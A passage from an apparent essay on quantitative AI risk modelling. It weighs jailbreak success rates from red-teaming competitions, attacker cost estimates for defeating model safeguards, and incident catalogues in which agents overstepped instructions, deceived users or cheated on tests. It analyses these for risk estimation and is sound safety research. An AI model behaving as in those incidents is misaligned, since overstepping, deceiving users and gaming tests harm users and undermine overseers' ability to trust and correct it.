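A constant probability of success fits the results of Gray Swan's public competitions badly. Across 26 AI models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8 percent of the messages got past a safeguard. If every message had that chance, someone who sent 100 would have a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent about 1,260 messages each on average, yet only 26 percent of participants ever succeeded. Some probably gave up early, but those who succeeded did so an average of 133 times each, which suggests that skill mattered a great deal.

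An attacker's cost may be a better parameter for safeguards than a success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each of four AI models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs varied more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no general method that cost less than about $14,000.

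An analyst can compare a cost with what an attacker stands to gain. In the ransomware model, each group makes 200 attacks a year, 6.4 percent succeed, and the average ransom is $165,000 per victim, counting those who don't pay. Each group therefore collects about $2.1 million a year, so a cost of $14,000 would not deter it, though it might deter an amateur.

Even a cost estimate can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a cheaper method. The analyst should therefore set an expiry date for any estimate that depends on attackers, as well as restart it after changes to the AI model. This answers only part of the objection, because past attacks can show what attackers have managed so far but put no firm limit on what they will try next.

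#### Nobody has a record of the worst outcomes

Counting past events cannot give the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Nuclear analysts instead count pump failures and other events that could lead to core damage. AI analysts could likewise count precursors, the lesser events that would come before a catastrophe.

The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* could support this. It includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone, and 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence in its logs. An analyst could use these stages to define parameters, but would need the number of uneventful runs to estimate a rate.

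Larger collections have the same gap. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports, 121 of which an automated classifier rated as severe. The reports are unverified, and there is no count of the tasks that went well. The severe share, 3.4 percent, isn't the probability that an incident is severe either, because people are more likely to report some incidents than others.

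*Dark Speculation* (2025) makes the deeper objection that an analyst can't list the outcomes of the most advanced AI and divide the probability among them, because some of the relevant events may be ones that nobody has imagined. With a new medicine, specialists often know what could go wrong.

That objection defeats any claim that a risk model captures the total risk from AI. Murray and colleagues accept that new kinds of attack would need a different approach from theirs. But a developer with thousands of test runs still has reason to estimate a cheating rate carefully. The rules can improve the numbers within a scenario that someone has thought of, and the analyst should label the result as the risk from the listed scenarios.

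#### Precise rules could lend weak numbers authority

A risk figure may look more trustworthy if its developer can say that it followed six rules, even if the figure's uncertainty has barely changed. In the three-step example, a developer who measures the chance of gathering data in the ransomware model with great care, but leaves the other steps to judgement, reduces the range of the result only from a factor of 4.0 to 3.9.

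Murray and colleagues argue that numbers help because experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is harder with a word such as "low". That is a good reason to publish numbers but a weaker reason to act on them. As a partial safeguard, modellers could report beside every result how much of its uncertainty comes from parameters with no record. In the example, virtually all the uncertainty left after the experiment would come from the two steps without a record, so readers could see that the range still rested on judgement. Nuclear PRAs would benefit from the same disclosure for common-cause failures.

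### Which parameters are ready

The rules suit some parameters much better than others:

| Parameter | Available record | Rules that could apply now |
|---|---|---|
| How often a particular agent cheats in a fixed set of tests | Events and runs | All six |
| How often a fixed set of attacks gets past a safeguard | Successes and attempts | All six, for those attacks only |
| How often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use | Developers' private logs | All six inside the company, but outsiders need the counts |
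| What it costs an attacker to defeat a safeguard | Results of organised attempts | Definition, decision test, restart and review, with an expiry date |
| How often each step of a real cyberattack succeeds | Mostly reports of successful attacks | Definition, decision test and review |
| How likely a catastrophe without precedent is | None | Definition and review of the reasoning |

Test rates are the best place to start because developers and outside testers can produce as many runs as they need, publish the counts, and repeat the tests after every change. Ordinary use matters more to the actual risk, but the main obstacle to measuring it is access to the data.

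An analyst who applied rule 3 to the real steps of an attack today would have to update with a record that leaves out most failures, which would make attackers look more successful than they are. Controlled experiments that compare people's results with and without AI could supply proper counts for some steps. Murray and colleagues note that these experiments are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers attacking an espionage target. For such steps, the developer should keep the experts' estimates, give their full range, and state that the decision depends on them.
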